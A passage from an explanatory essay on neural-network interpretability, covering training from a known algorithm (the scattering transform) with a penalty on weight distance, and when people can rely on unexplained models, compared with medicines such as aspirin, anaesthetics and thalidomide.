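That conclusion goes further than their argument supports. If small differences can change the result of training, people may have to run it to find out what it produces, but they can still examine the network afterwards. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted which frequencies their network would use, but they found them all in the trained network.

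### Starting from a known algorithm

One alternative is to start training from a mechanism that people already understand. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) tried this with networks that classify textures in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They set the starting weights so that the network exactly computed the *scattering transform*, a known algorithm. This algorithm filters an image for local patterns of different sizes and directions, measures their strength, repeats the process on the results, and averages over areas of the image.

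Ordinary training could move the weights so far that this description no longer applied. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = *λ* × (distance from the starting weights)²

A larger *λ* keeps the network closer to the original, known algorithm. That algorithm does not need to classify images well itself, as long as a good classifier is close to it.

Keeping a network's weights close to their starting values also limits overfitting, which happens when a network does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on this gap that grows roughly in proportion to *R*/√*M*, where *R* is the distance the weights may move and *M* is the number of training examples. Halving the distance therefore gives about the same limit with a quarter of the examples. The result requires that small changes in the network's weights cause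 only small changes in its outputs.

On four image datasets, the method did better than the alternatives when there were very few training examples. The trained filters still resembled the originals, which is some evidence that the known description still applied. But with more data, a rival network with fixed filters and other trainable layers did better on the images least like textures.

Even if training leaves the weights close to their original values, the original explanation may no longer hold, especially for rare inputs, so the trained network still needs testing. The method also requires a suitable algorithm to start from. One exists for textures, but nobody has written an algorithm that converses nearly as well as a language model.

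### Relying on something nobody can explain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without an explanation to an oracle, whose answers people can believe only for external reasons, such as its track record. People already rely on many medicines this way. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still can't fully explain how they cause unconsciousness.

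An anaesthetist can tell whether a patient is unconscious without a complete explanation of how the drugs work, and can watch for trouble and adjust the dose during the operation. Many patients have also had similar operations under the same drugs, so there is a record of cases like the next one.

Thalidomide did not have these advantages. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its withdrawal in 1961. Its record in other adults did not show how it would affect an embryo, and the harm became visible only months later. Tests on pregnant rats might not have revealed the harm either, because rats are much less sensitive to this effect.

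Go players can reasonably study with KataGo without knowing how it works, because a mistake does little harm. The new arrangements that AlphaEvolve found for Ramsey numbers require no trust in the program, since a computer can check them. A hospital has a much weaker case for relying on an X-ray network's record elsewhere, and should test the network on its own patients before adopting it.

Test results tend to stay valid longer for medicines than for AI models, because human bodies change very little from one decade to the next. Developers may update a model several times a year, and the GPT-4o update showed how much a single change can alter a model's behaviour. Most medicines also face no opponent that adapts to them, but bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that once cured nearly everyone may stop working. Doctors therefore keep checking which antibiotics still work, and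 a system that people have reason to attack needs the same continued testing.
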